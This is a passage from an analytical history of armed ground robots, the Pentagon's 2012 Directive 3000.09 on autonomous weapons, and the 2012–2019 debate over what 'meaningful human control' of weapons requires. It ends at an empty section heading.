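She began with the limits of remote control. A Predator pilot can sit in Nevada, but the operator of a ground robot cannot, because the signals would have to go through satellites 22,300 miles (about 36,000 kilometres) up. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and down, so sending video to the operator and a command back takes about half a second. Even if the operator decides instantly, a robot moving at three feet (0.9 metres) per second, a slow walking pace, travels 18 inches (46 centimetres) in that time. At the top speed of SWORDS it would travel three and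 a half feet. A pilot can see a mountain from miles away, whereas a robot turning a corner in a tunnel may reach a bomb before the order to stop arrives.

Moving the operator closer solves that problem, but the operator may then come under fire too while trying to understand a scene through a camera. In a town, concrete, stone and steel weaken the radio signals so much that the operator has to be within a few dozen yards of the robot.

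This led Shay to an argument from the law of war. The robot's cameras gave a narrower and poorer view than human eyes, and the operator had to watch the screen while also looking out for nearby threats. She expected operators to make more mistakes about who was a civilian in wars where fighters wore no uniform and lived among the population.

She also thought armed robots would undermine the counterinsurgency campaigns, which depended on winning people's trust. Driving a robot into a family's home and opening fire "hardly shows respect" for the people living there, she wrote. It would also suggest that the United States would rather risk their lives than its own soldiers' lives.

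Her third argument was that soldiers have the right to inflict harm because they protect others and accept danger in return, so using a robot to kill merely to stay safe breaks that bargain. She cited a 2006 army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. Only about 40 per cent agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about 10 per cent admitted mistreating them or damaging their property. Shay thought it unwise to give such troops a weapon that distanced them further from the effects of their actions.

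She then answered three arguments for arming the robots:

- Armed Predators were already in use, so armed ground robots might seem a natural next step. Shay replied that a Predator can reach remote places where there are no troops, and wait for a moment when fewer bystanders are near. A ground robot's operator is already close to the target, and a soldier can approach more quietly than the robot.
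- Robots could save soldiers' lives. She agreed, but the lives of Iraqi and Afghan civilians mattered at least as much, and she thought the robots would put more of them at risk.
- Robots might cost less than soldiers. Each one still needed its own operator, and someone to repair it. Saving money was no use if the mission failed.

Shay did not consider that a robot could make its operator more patient. A soldier in a doorway may have to shoot before being sure of the target, but a robot's operator can wait, because the robot is the one being shot at. Joe Dyer, who ran the military division of the rival company iRobot, told a reporter that "a robot can shoot second". This is a good argument if the operator is somewhere safe, but much weaker if the operator is a few dozen yards away and also under attack. The survey also supports Shay less than she suggests, because it shows what soldiers thought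 of civilians, and she had no data on whether working through a screen made them behave worse. Her counterinsurgency argument has held up best, because it would still hold if the robot had a better camera. It applies much less to a battle between two armies in a place that civilians have left.

Peter Singer expected the weakness of the radio link to push militaries toward robots that could fire without human control. He pointed out in *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) that an enemy could disable a remotely operated robot by cutting its link, so officers who wanted to keep a human in the loop also wanted an exception for a robot that had lost contact. They found it easier to accept a robot that only fired back. Some manufacturers had already built robots that automatically pointed a laser at a sniper, and an officer told Singer that nothing technical prevented them from firing a bullet instead.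 In 2007 the army asked companies to propose a system that could engage targets with no human intervention.

### MAARS

Foster-Miller's next robot, the Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System (MAARS), kept the decision to fire with the operator. It weighed 350 pounds (159 kilograms) fully armed and carried a machine gun and four grenade launchers in a fully rotating turret. Operators could drive it by voice but had to enter the command to fire by hand, according to *Combat Robot Ready for Limelight*, published by AFCEA, an American association for military communications.

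MAARS also partly met Shay's objections. An operator could talk to people through its loudspeaker, lower the gun or turn it away from them, and use pepper spray, smoke or a dazzling laser before resorting to lethal force. But the operator still had to rely on cameras to see.

Soldiers tried MAARS in exercises at Fort Benning, Georgia, in late 2008. Dean said it got close enough to the opposing side to pick up conversations, and "killed" every team sent to destroy it. Lieutenant Colonel Matt England, who worked on soldiers' equipment at the base, was more cautious, saying that the trials were not rigorous and involved no live fire.

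England also worried about how the robot would affect a nine-soldier squad. The soldier driving it could not use their own weapon. The others might have to give the robot covering fire, and if it broke down, they would have to stop the enemy from taking its machine gun. Soldiers might therefore risk their lives to protect the robot, which would defeat its main purpose.

MAARS had no funded programme either. AFCEA's *Robots Up in Arms* later reported that three army units were preparing to take robots carrying nonlethal weapons to war, and the army might field an armed type as early as 2013. In 2016 Holland Michel and Gettinger reported that MAARS had never been deployed.

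### Sentry guns and their buyers

A gun that stays in one place avoids several of these problems. It cannot run into anything during a delay, it can use a cable instead of a radio, and nobody has to escort it through a town. Examples include Israel's remotely fired Sentry Tech guns on the Gaza border and South Korea's SGR-A1, which Samsung developed for the border with the North. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that the SGR-A1 alerted a command centre, where soldiers decided whether to fire. It also reportedly had an automatic mode.

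The Super aEgis II, the South Korean turret with three modes that DODAAM unveiled in 2010, provides the clearest evidence of what buyers wanted. "Our original version had an auto-firing system," Jungsuk Park, one of the company's engineers, says in *Killer robots soldiers that never sleep* (2016). He says all the customers asked for safeguards because they were afraid the gun might make a mistake. DODAAM added the password and the manual firing command, although its engineers had no technical difficulty with automatic fire.

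Park's account is believable, partly because he admitted that DODAAM had first built a gun that fired by itself, but he had a product to defend, and nobody seems to have published the customers' own requirements. His account suggests that the buyers chose to keep a human in the loop. They could presumably change their minds, since the turret kept its unsupervised mode. Army Guide's *Super aEgis I Robot*, a catalogue entry for a sister model, advertises both "manual" and "autonomous" firing.

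### Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9 is a remotely operated vehicle the size of a small tank, with a 30 mm cannon and machine guns. Its designers intended it to work up to three kilometres from its operator. The Russian military tested it in Syria, and in April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a defence ministry institute, described the results at a conference in St Petersburg.

Russia's unmanned mini-tank performed badly in combat trials in Syria. Among low buildings, operators could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away. Bendett (2018) reports in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* that they lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* adds that the cannon was slow to fire six times and failed completely once. Operators could not identify targets beyond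 two kilometres through the cameras, and the vehicle could fire only when stationary because its weapons were not stabilised.

Dean and Zecca had described some of the same limits in SWORDS 12 years earlier. The Uran-9 was heavier and had a bigger gun, but it still depended on a radio link that worked badly among buildings, and it still had to stop to shoot. It is unclear how long the trials lasted, so the 19 losses cannot be converted into a failure rate. Neither Bendett nor Defence Blog gives a cause for each loss, though Anisimov listed short communication range among the general problems of such vehicles. It is also unclear whether the Uran-9 stopped or kept moving while its operators had no control, which matters as much as how often they lost control because the vehicle carried a cannon.

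Anisimov concluded that such vehicles would not be effective in combat for another 10 to 15 years. Until then, he suggested using them alongside other forces, preferably for a single attack on a fortified position, with repair crews nearby. Bendett, an American analyst of the Russian military, thought a version that did not need constant control might eventually do better.

### Fahey's warning

SWORDS never had the accident that Fahey feared, but armed ground robots were still delayed. Almost a decade after the three robots went to Iraq, Magnuson found no armed ground robots in the US inventory and no funded programme for one in the army or the Marine Corps. Trust had suffered after a robot moved unexpectedly, although nobody was hurt, and the army had also lacked money, tactics and a clear reason to prefer the robot to a gun on a tripod.

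Other military programs have survived much worse accidents. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 killed three allied airmen, and the army kept the system. Strange Horizons pointed out that 30 deaths in testing had not stopped the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. It also recalled that an early Predator malfunctioned over the Balkans and nearly hit a primary school, yet the military remained just as enthusiastic. Commanders badly wanted what those machines could do. Nobody had shown that a squad was better off with SWORDS, so it took very little to stop it.

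Fahey was also speaking only about the United States. Elsewhere, Iran unveiled an armed ground robot in 2008, DODAAM sold its turrets, and Russia kept working on combat vehicles after the Uran-9's failures. Anisimov's forecast ran to at least 2028, but armed ground robots were fighting in Ukraine well before then.

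## The Pentagon's first rules on autonomous weapons, 2007 to 2022

In 2007, the US Army asked companies for a system that could attack without human intervention. The Pentagon had no department-wide policy on autonomy in weapons until it issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. In the years between, its planners expected machines to take over more and more of an attack, but they left open whether a machine should ever decide to fire.

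### What officials expected before 2012

In 2007, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* estimated that software would need at least another decade to recognise targets in natural conditions. The department wanted more autonomy partly to save staff and radio bandwidth. A drone that interpreted its own pictures could send a few words of text instead of streaming video, which needs far more bandwidth. The roadmap said that rules of engagement would then have to change so that people could "trust" the text without the video. A commander could still approve every attack under such rules, but could no longer check what the drone had seen.

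Two years later, the Department of Defense's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* left the decision to fire with a human operator "for a significant period into the future". Officials expected to automate many other parts of the firing sequence, but thought the decision itself was unlikely to become fully automatic until concerns about law, rules of engagement and safety were resolved. Congress, meanwhile, was pressing for more unmanned weapons. A defence law for 2001 had set the goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned by 2010.

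The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of May 2009 looked further ahead, to 2047. It expected that by then computers would help complete the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting in microseconds or nanoseconds. People would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring certain decisions instead of taking part in them. Before any machine could make lethal decisions, the plan said, political and military leaders would have to settle whether it should have that power, in what circumstances and within what limits, and who would answer for its mistakes. The plan called for them to settle these questions soon, so that policy would guide the technology.

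They also wanted the people on the loop to be able to override the machine instantly. That seems hard to reconcile with the speeds they predicted, because nobody can veto a decision that a computer makes and acts on within a microsecond. The person could stop the next attack or set limits beforehand, but that is a much smaller role than "override" suggests.

By 2011 the Department of Defense sounded firmer about human control. Its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* said that people made every decision to attack with the armed unmanned systems then in use, and would keep doing so "for the foreseeable future". It also mentioned a goal of gradually reducing human control and decision-making in the unmanned part of the force.

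The Pentagon had also asked its advisers on the Defense Science Board for ways to use autonomy more aggressively. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), published four months before the directive, the board said the military was using too little autonomy. Aircraft that could have landed themselves or planned their own routes often did not, partly because commanders and operators did not trust the software.

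The board's own findings suggest they had reasons for this. The services had rushed unmanned systems to war and fielded autonomous technology without formal testing, and troops often first learned to use the systems in combat. The board also linked brittle automation to friendly-fire deaths, citing Hawley's work on the Patriot missile system.

The board advised the Pentagon to stop sorting machines into "levels of autonomy" and to ask instead which tasks the person and the computer each do at a given stage of the mission. SIPRI's researchers later took a similar approach. The board added that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". This is true if supervision includes setting limits in the software, but a crew cannot recall a Harpy after launching it.

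### What the directive required

Deputy defence secretary Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. Scharre led the working group that drafted it and later wrote a commentary on the revised version (Scharre, 2023).

Much of the 15-page text is about reliability. The Department of Defense wanted to make "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. It defined these as uses of force that harm people or objects the operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. Possible causes included coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error and failures of communication between operator and machine. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 fit this definition well because the crews mistook the aircraft for missiles.

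The directive's central rule was that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment could come from a commander planning an operation rather than the operator at the controls. It did not have to involve steering or firing the weapon by hand. The Congressional Research Service interprets it as broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A separate rule required everyone who authorised, directed or operated such a weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war.

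The services had to test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unplanned behaviour. The weapon had to finish an attack within the time its commander intended. If it couldn't, it had to stop or request further instructions. If engineers changed the software, testers had to check that the safety features still worked and examine every new state the system could enter.

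Some of the rules addressed problems like those Hawley had found in Patriot. In his account of the second 2003 shootdown, for example, an officer readied a launcher without expecting it to fire. The directive required that trained operators could readily understand the controls, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services also had to certify their operators' training. But the directive contained no figures, such as a maximum error rate or minimum hours of training, so it left the services to decide what was good enough.

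### Who had to approve what

These duties applied to every weapon the directive covered. The directive excluded cyber weapons, mines, and unguided or manually guided munitions, among other things. It bound only the Pentagon, so it did not apply to the CIA's armed drones.

Three types of weapon needed no approval beyond the Pentagon's ordinary process for developing and buying weapons:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. If one of these was on an unmanned vehicle or aircraft and lost its radio link, it must not go on to select new targets.
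- Autonomous weapons under human supervision that defended a manned base, or a manned ship, vehicle or aircraft from on board. They could be used only against attacks that were very urgent or threatened to overwhelm the defence, and could not select people as targets.
- Autonomous weapons that used non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment. Kinetic force is physical force, such as a bullet or a blast.

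Any other weapon needed a senior review, in which the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they examined the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they needed evidence that the weapon worked under realistic conditions, that operators could understand it, that training and doctrine were ready, and that lawyers had completed their review.

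Commanders also needed this approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that took it outside the three exempt types. A new mission could therefore require a review even if the hardware stayed the same.

### Four weapons under the 2012 rules

The table applies these rules to four weapons. The United States never had to assess two of them this way, because SWORDS had left Iraq before the directive existed and the Harpy is Israeli.

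| Weapon | Category | Senior review? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWORDS armed robot | Semi-autonomous at most | No | The operator chooses every target |
| Phalanx on a crewed warship, supervised | Autonomous, with human supervision | No | It defends its own ship against urgent attacks |
| Homing missile that locks on after launch | Semi-autonomous, if the crew has chosen the target | No | The crew's tactics make the seeker likely to find only that target |
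| Harpy radar-hunting munition | Autonomous | Yes, twice | It selects a radar that no operator has chosen, and destroys it |

SWORDS had so little autonomy that it might not even have counted as semi-autonomous, and it ignored commands that arrived late, which was consistent with the rule on lost radio links. An officer described to Singer a robot that could have shot back at a sniper automatically. Because that robot would have selected a person as its target, it would have needed senior approval even with an operator watching.

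The Phalanx is exempt only because it meets several conditions at once. It would have needed the review if it had been unsupervised or on a ship without a crew, although the 2023 reissue relaxed the rule on crewless ships. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, puts the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis under the same exemption. The Pentagon thus exempted from senior review a type of weapon that had killed three airmen by mistake in 2003. There was a decent case for the exemption because crews have so little time, but the lack of time makes the people supervising these weapons the least likely to catch a mistake. The directive also did not explain whether a piloted aircraft counted as a human target or as equipment.

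With the homing missile, the classification depends on probability, because the crew's tactics must "maximize the probability" that the seeker finds only the chosen target. Suppose a crew fires at a ship that is still too far away for the seeker to detect. If the ship can travel at 30 knots (56 kilometres per hour) and the missile takes ten minutes to arrive, the ship could be anywhere within about 9.3 kilometres of its last known position. That is an area of

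π × 9.3² ≈ 270 square kilometres.

If other ships are scattered at random, with one in every 1,000 square kilometres on average, the chance that at least one of them is in that area is

1 − e^(−270/1000) ≈ 24 per cent.

A five-minute flight lowers the chance to between 6 and 7 per cent, and a 20-minute flight raises it to about 66 per cent. A crew can improve these odds with fresher information about the ship's position, or with a seeker that can tell one kind of ship from another. But the directive set no minimum probability. A weapon fired a short distance into empty sea and one fired a long distance into a busy strait could both count as semi-autonomous, provided the crew had chosen a target and done its best to isolate it.

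The Harpy fits none of the exemptions. The third exempt group covers only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, so it excludes the Harpy, which physically destroys its target, even though the directive's glossary includes weapons that home in on radars under "electronic attack". However, a crew that had located one particular radar and launched the munition at that one alone could argue that the weapon was semi-autonomous.

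The United States once worked on something similar. Gubrud (2015), a critic of autonomous weapons writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small cruise missile meant to circle over a battlefield looking for tanks, missile launchers or soldiers. The programme ended in 2005 amid doubts about whether the weapon was reliable, controllable and legal. Under the 2012 rules, the missile would have needed both approvals.

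### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The directive let the three officials approve a lethal autonomous weapon if they thought it met the conditions, but many people took it for a ban. Human Rights Watch called it "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons", and Wired ran a headline saying that a human would always decide when a robot kills you. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2016 that there were "no proscriptions" on developing such weapons, only a much more rigorous process of review and approval, according to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016). Gubrud, who opposed these weapons as strongly as Human Rights Watch did, read the directive as an instruction to develop them.

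The original directive was due to expire on 21 November 2022 unless the Pentagon renewed it, and some observers mistakenly concluded that the Pentagon was only putting off killer robots until then. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) explains that all the department's directives have a limited life. This one did not ban autonomous weapons, and if it had lapsed, the Pentagon would have lost its special review of them. An administrative update in 2017 removed the expiry date from the text.

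The other common mistake is to think that the directive required a human in the loop. The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it, but even officers responsible for new weapons believed the requirement existed. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop" and that somebody had to authorise each engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says he "is simply wrong".

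The rules were also unusually permissive in Pelini's area of work. A gun that automatically shot down drones attacking a manned base could have qualified for the second exemption if an operator watched it and could intervene. With senior approval, the Pentagon could have fielded one that nobody supervised.

Kahn reports that some leaders in the department treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons, so the directive may have discouraged projects it did not forbid.

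### "Appropriate" and the waiver

The Pentagon never defined "appropriate". US officials defended the omission in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service. They argued that no fixed level of human judgment could suit every weapon, type of warfare and function within a weapon. This is a fair point, since a sailor whose ship is under missile attack has to make very different judgments from a commander planning to bomb a town.

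But that doesn't mean there should be no minimum level of human judgment. Without one, reviewers who wanted to reject a weapon for lack of human judgment would have had little in the text to cite. The requirement to finish an attack within the commander's intended time probably restrained designers more, because testers could check it. Gubrud thought the precautions were so ordinary that they should arguably apply to any weapon.

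The directive also allowed the deputy secretary to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military operational need". The legal review was still compulsory, and so was ordinary testing, which another part of the directive required. An armed force at war may well need a weapon before three senior offices can finish reviewing it. But urgency had caused problems before, both with SWORDS and with the untested systems that the Defense Science Board had described.

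The 2012 policy did not require the Pentagon to tell Congress or the public when it granted a waiver. The next version kept the waiver, and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) recommends that the Pentagon limit its use and make the reviews transparent.

### Gubrud's objection

Gubrud was more worried about weapons that never reached the review. A semi-autonomous weapon could search for targets, identify them, rank them and attack, as long as a person had "selected" the target. The directive defined selection only as the determination that a target, or a specific group of targets, is to be engaged. Gubrud asked whether an operator could select a target by its type, location or behaviour, and how a weapon that found a group but could hit only one member would choose. The operator could also make the selection before the weapon began to search,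 so the weapon could in effect be sent out to find its own targets.

Gubrud's main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, then entering production. In a video from its maker, Lockheed Martin, the missile steers around unexpected threats, looks for an enemy fleet, picks out one ship among several and plans its final approach, all without contact with a person. In December 2013 Gubrud asked officials at a Pentagon robotics event whether this was an autonomous weapon, and got no answer. John Markoff, a New York Times reporter, later confirmed that the Pentagon classified the missile as semi-autonomous, so it did not need the senior review.

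Scharre replied with Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy. They suggested clearer wording, under which a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged". They preferred to keep the word "decision" for people, because applying it to weapons would raise murky questions about machine intelligence and free will. They also cited the Wren, a Nazi-era German torpedo that homed in on the noise of a ship's propeller. If weapons like that were autonomous, they argued, autonomous weapons had existed for decades and the debate was "a lot of fuss for nothing".

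Gubrud answered that machines do make decisions. As an anti-ship missile approaches an unknown ship, its computer compares radar and infrared signals with stored data and calculates how well they match. Engineers must choose how close a match triggers an attack. They cannot require certainty, because the missile would then never hit anything. The missile may therefore decide wrongly and could hit a cruise liner. Gubrud proposed calling any weapon autonomous once it operates without further human intervention, and then listing the types that a treaty should allow, such as supervised defences against incoming munitions. He wanted to ban weapons that hunt for targets, like the new missile.

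Both sides accepted that a homing missile does a good deal by itself, but they disagreed about how to describe its mistakes. Scharre and Horowitz held that a missile that hits the wrong ship has failed to carry out a human decision, while Gubrud held that it has made a bad decision of its own. Scharre and Horowitz's description works well for a short flight towards a ship that is alone on the sea. Gubrud's becomes more convincing as the flight gets longer and the sea more crowded, because the missile then has to rule out more ships that nobody chose. The directive treated the two situations alike. The Pentagon was right that a definition covering every homing weapon since the 1940s would not separate new dangers from old ones, but it could have limited the area or duration of the search. The 2023 version tried to clarify what a target group is, but in 2026 Just Security still found it unclear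 how the Pentagon interpreted the term.

### The review that no weapon had needed

In 2019, about seven years after the directive was issued, Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo the Senior Review".

Breaking Defense suggested that no proposed weapon may have combined enough autonomy with the power to kill to need the review, or that the Pentagon may have waived it for any that did. The word "required" is consistent with a waiver, but the site reported no evidence of one.

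If no weapon had qualified, there could have been several reasons. Horowitz pointed out in 2023 that the review did not apply to early research, and the most advanced autonomous weapons were still experimental. Scharre said that under the original directive it "wasn't necessarily clear" whom to talk to or how to start the process. Kahn describes officials who saw the review as a barrier, and they may have avoided proposing anything that would need it. Gubrud had argued in 2015 that almost all the new weapons counted as semi-autonomous, which would have left little to review.

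These explanations are compatible, and together they can account for the statement without secret waivers. The exemptions covered most of what the military already used, and the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which would clearly have needed the review, had ended long before. But one cannot tell from the statement whether officials avoided building autonomous weapons or only avoided classifying them that way.

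The Pentagon later became less forthcoming. When campaigners asked in January 2023 how it had used the review, it told them it could not comment on specific weapons, according to Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Two months later, Kahn found no evidence that any weapon had gone through the review.

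## What "meaningful human control" was meant to require, 2012 to 2019

On 19 November 2012, two days before Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. Its report, *Losing Humanity*, argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that help restrain the killing of civilians, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the harm they did. But every weapon is under some human control, since somebody has to build it, send it out and switch it on, so campaigners needed a way to say how much control was enough. Five months later, the British group Article 36 proposed the phrase "meaningful human control".

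### A reply to the British government

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, had told parliament that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". But a 2011 doctrine note from his own ministry said that a drone able to find a target and report it was "only a small technical step" from one that fired based on data from its own sensors. It said this would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

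Both statements could be true if "human control" meant only that a person had set up the mission. Article 36 replied that somebody would set the parameters of any autonomous weapon, so that could not be enough. It asked for three things:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects.
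- Action: a person does something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

The group wanted meaningful human control over each attack. One attack could include several targets, but control would no longer be meaningful if the weapon went on to further attacks that each needed fresh thought.

In November 2013, Article 36's memo to diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, explained why it was inadequate to describe a person as "in", "on" or "touching" the loop. A person could simply press a fire button every time a light came on, and the weapon would still count as having a human in the loop.

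Human Rights Watch took up the phrase the same month, asking for meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions". By 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, had noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Some meant control over the weapon, while others meant control over its critical functions, such as selecting targets. The difference matters because an officer who can recall a drone at any time has control over the weapon but may know nothing about the truck it is about to hit.

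Article 36 applied its idea of meaningful human control to weapons already in service. Some artillery shells and bombs use sensors to search a chosen area, then strike the first object that matches a stored pattern, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine. Article 36 (2014) pointed out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might match too, and that neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects did. It asked governments to explain how they controlled these weapons, but did not say that the weapons were beyond meaningful control.

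### Four elements

Richard Moyes, who ran Article 36, worked out a fuller version with the political scientist Heather Roff. Article 36 (2016) lists four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It responds as expected, fails safely, and makes sense to the people who use it.
- Users have accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the place where it will operate.
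- A person makes a timely judgement and acts on it, and timely intervention remains possible.
- Accountability extends beyond the commander to those who produce and maintain the weapon and supply the information.

Control in this version is a matter of degree. In equally complex surroundings, Moyes argued, a weapon that searches a larger area or for a longer time is less predictable and so less controlled. Suppose a commander has just checked that an area is empty, and civilian vehicles enter it at random, one every two hours on average. The chance that at least one has entered after *t* hours is

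1 − e^(−t/2),

which is 4 per cent after five minutes, 39 per cent after an hour and 92 per cent after five hours. If a larger area lets in twice as many vehicles, the figure after an hour rises to 63 per cent.

Moyes also made a legal argument that did not depend on how capable the machines became. He argued that the law of war places duties on people, and that it requires those who decide on an attack to judge a specific objective in the circumstances at the time. A machine therefore cannot lawfully go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. This argument relies heavily on how much counts as "an attack". Moyes feared that autonomy would lead people to stretch the word to cover a whole operation. He said attacks needed boundaries in space and time, but the four elements do not set any.

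The word "timely" can be read just as broadly. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that it could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system or process could do the intervening. Nobody can react in a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), so an automatic cut-off could satisfy that part of the definition. An automatic cut-off makes sense for missile defence, but accepting one greatly weakens a standard of human control.

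### Catapults and light bulbs

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who had defended the Pentagon's definitions against Gubrud, worried that a strict standard would condemn weapons that people had long accepted. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) criticized a 2014 proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). ICRAC wanted the commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a way to stop the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers had lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be stopped once released. They thought a standard rarely or never met in war could not show what was new about autonomy.

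They proposed three components instead: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully; and proper design, testing and training give operators effective control.

A quick decision can still count as meaningful control on this definition. A fighter pilot may have a few seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, which the pilot can detect only through sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre counted that as meaningful control because the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge to judge whether to fire. They contrasted the pilot with someone in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. They also accepted the supervised automatic defences that at least 30 countries had, since people set the rules, switch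 the system on and can switch it off.

Their objection to "full" awareness is convincing, but they derived their own definition from current practice, so it is no surprise that current practice meets it. They cited the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as a real example of an accountability gap, in which a weapon hits the wrong target and nobody answers for it, yet they also treated Patriot in automatic mode as an acceptable supervised defence. They could reply that its crews had not had the proper training that their third component requires, but then supervision alone is little evidence of meaningful human control.

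*Meaning-less Human Control*, a later study of 28 air defence systems, objects more broadly to using existing weapons as the benchmark. It found that these systems had made a reduced human role in targeting seem normal and "appropriate", without policymakers stating this as a rule. If so, the long acceptance of a weapon is poor evidence that humans have enough control over it.

Horowitz and Scharre were not necessarily recommending the phrase. In a statement to the UN talks, the Washington think tank CNAS, which published their primer, left open whether the concept was useful or necessary (CNAS, 2015).

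### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, applied a theory from the philosophy of free will to people and machines working together. The theory, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, holds that people are responsible for an action only when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a stranger in danger outside and know that they ought to help, but still be unable to leave the house, because the process behind their behaviour does not respond to that reason.

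Their tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them. They adapted this from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which asks what someone would believe if the facts were different. Suppose a commander wants to avoid any attack that would hit children. The system must then meet two tests:

- If children were at the target, the system would register them and hold fire.
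- If there were no children there, it would not report any.

A good record is not enough for a system to pass the test. The two philosophers describe software that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs almost perfectly, but by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The Patriot computer made a similar error in 2003, when it classified a Tornado coming in to land as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria for such missiles were broad enough to fit the aircraft.

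The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be present at the attack. Similarly, a drunk driver may be in no state to make decisions at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the choice to drink.

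Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody then both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use, so it is not under meaningful human control. Hawley's account of Patriot, an over-automated system whose crews trusted it too much, comes close to this.

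A commander can have meaningful control in this sense and still commit a crime by knowingly using an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. Meaningful control also does not require an operator for every attack. Some lawyers had argued that a person must make a decision close to the time of each attack, while others thought NATO's planning procedures were enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed that people could exercise control from a distance, but doubted that commanders understood autonomous weapons well enough for procedures alone to ensure it. They also thought that the robots of the time could not track the relevant reasons on a messy battlefield.

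The account leaves open whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. People who disagree about a weapon will probably disagree about these questions too.

### A gun crew and a fast approver

Two cases show where the definitions conflict. In one, a crew supervises a ship's automatic gun. They set its limits, switched it on and can stop it, but they do not approve individual shots. In the other, software sends an operator a new target every few seconds, and the weapon fires only if the operator presses a key. The operator sees an image and a label but cannot find out why the software chose that target.

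| Definition | Crew supervising the gun | Operator approving in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Passes only if switching on the gun counts as starting one attack | Fails: acts, but lacks information |
| ICRAC, 2014 | Fails: no time to deliberate | Fails: no time to deliberate |
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Passes, with good testing and training | Fails, unless given enough information to judge lawfulness |
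| Article 36, 2016 | Probably passes on open sea | Fails: presses a button without understanding |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018 | Passes if the gun reliably tells threats from other objects and someone understands and answers for it | Depends mostly on the software and the people behind it |

Under the loop terms, the operator would have more control than the gun crew, because the operator approves every target. Most of these definitions reverse that order. However, the gun crew could lose control if they sailed into a strait with many airliners overhead, even if the equipment stayed the same. The gun would be less predictable there, and its measurements of path and speed might no longer be enough to distinguish threats from everything else.

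Giving the operator live video, an explanation of the software's output and knowledge of the area would satisfy Horowitz and Scharre, even if each decision still took only seconds. ICRAC would presumably still object that the decisions were too fast.

A system could meet the tracking and tracing conditions even if its operator approved everything without looking, provided that the software was excellent and a commander understood it and accepted responsibility. It could pass because it would behave in the same way without the operator. Article 36 wants a person to exercise judgement over each attack, so it would reject this arrangement. Experiments can test how carefully real operators check what a machine proposes.

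### The pilot who never sees the target

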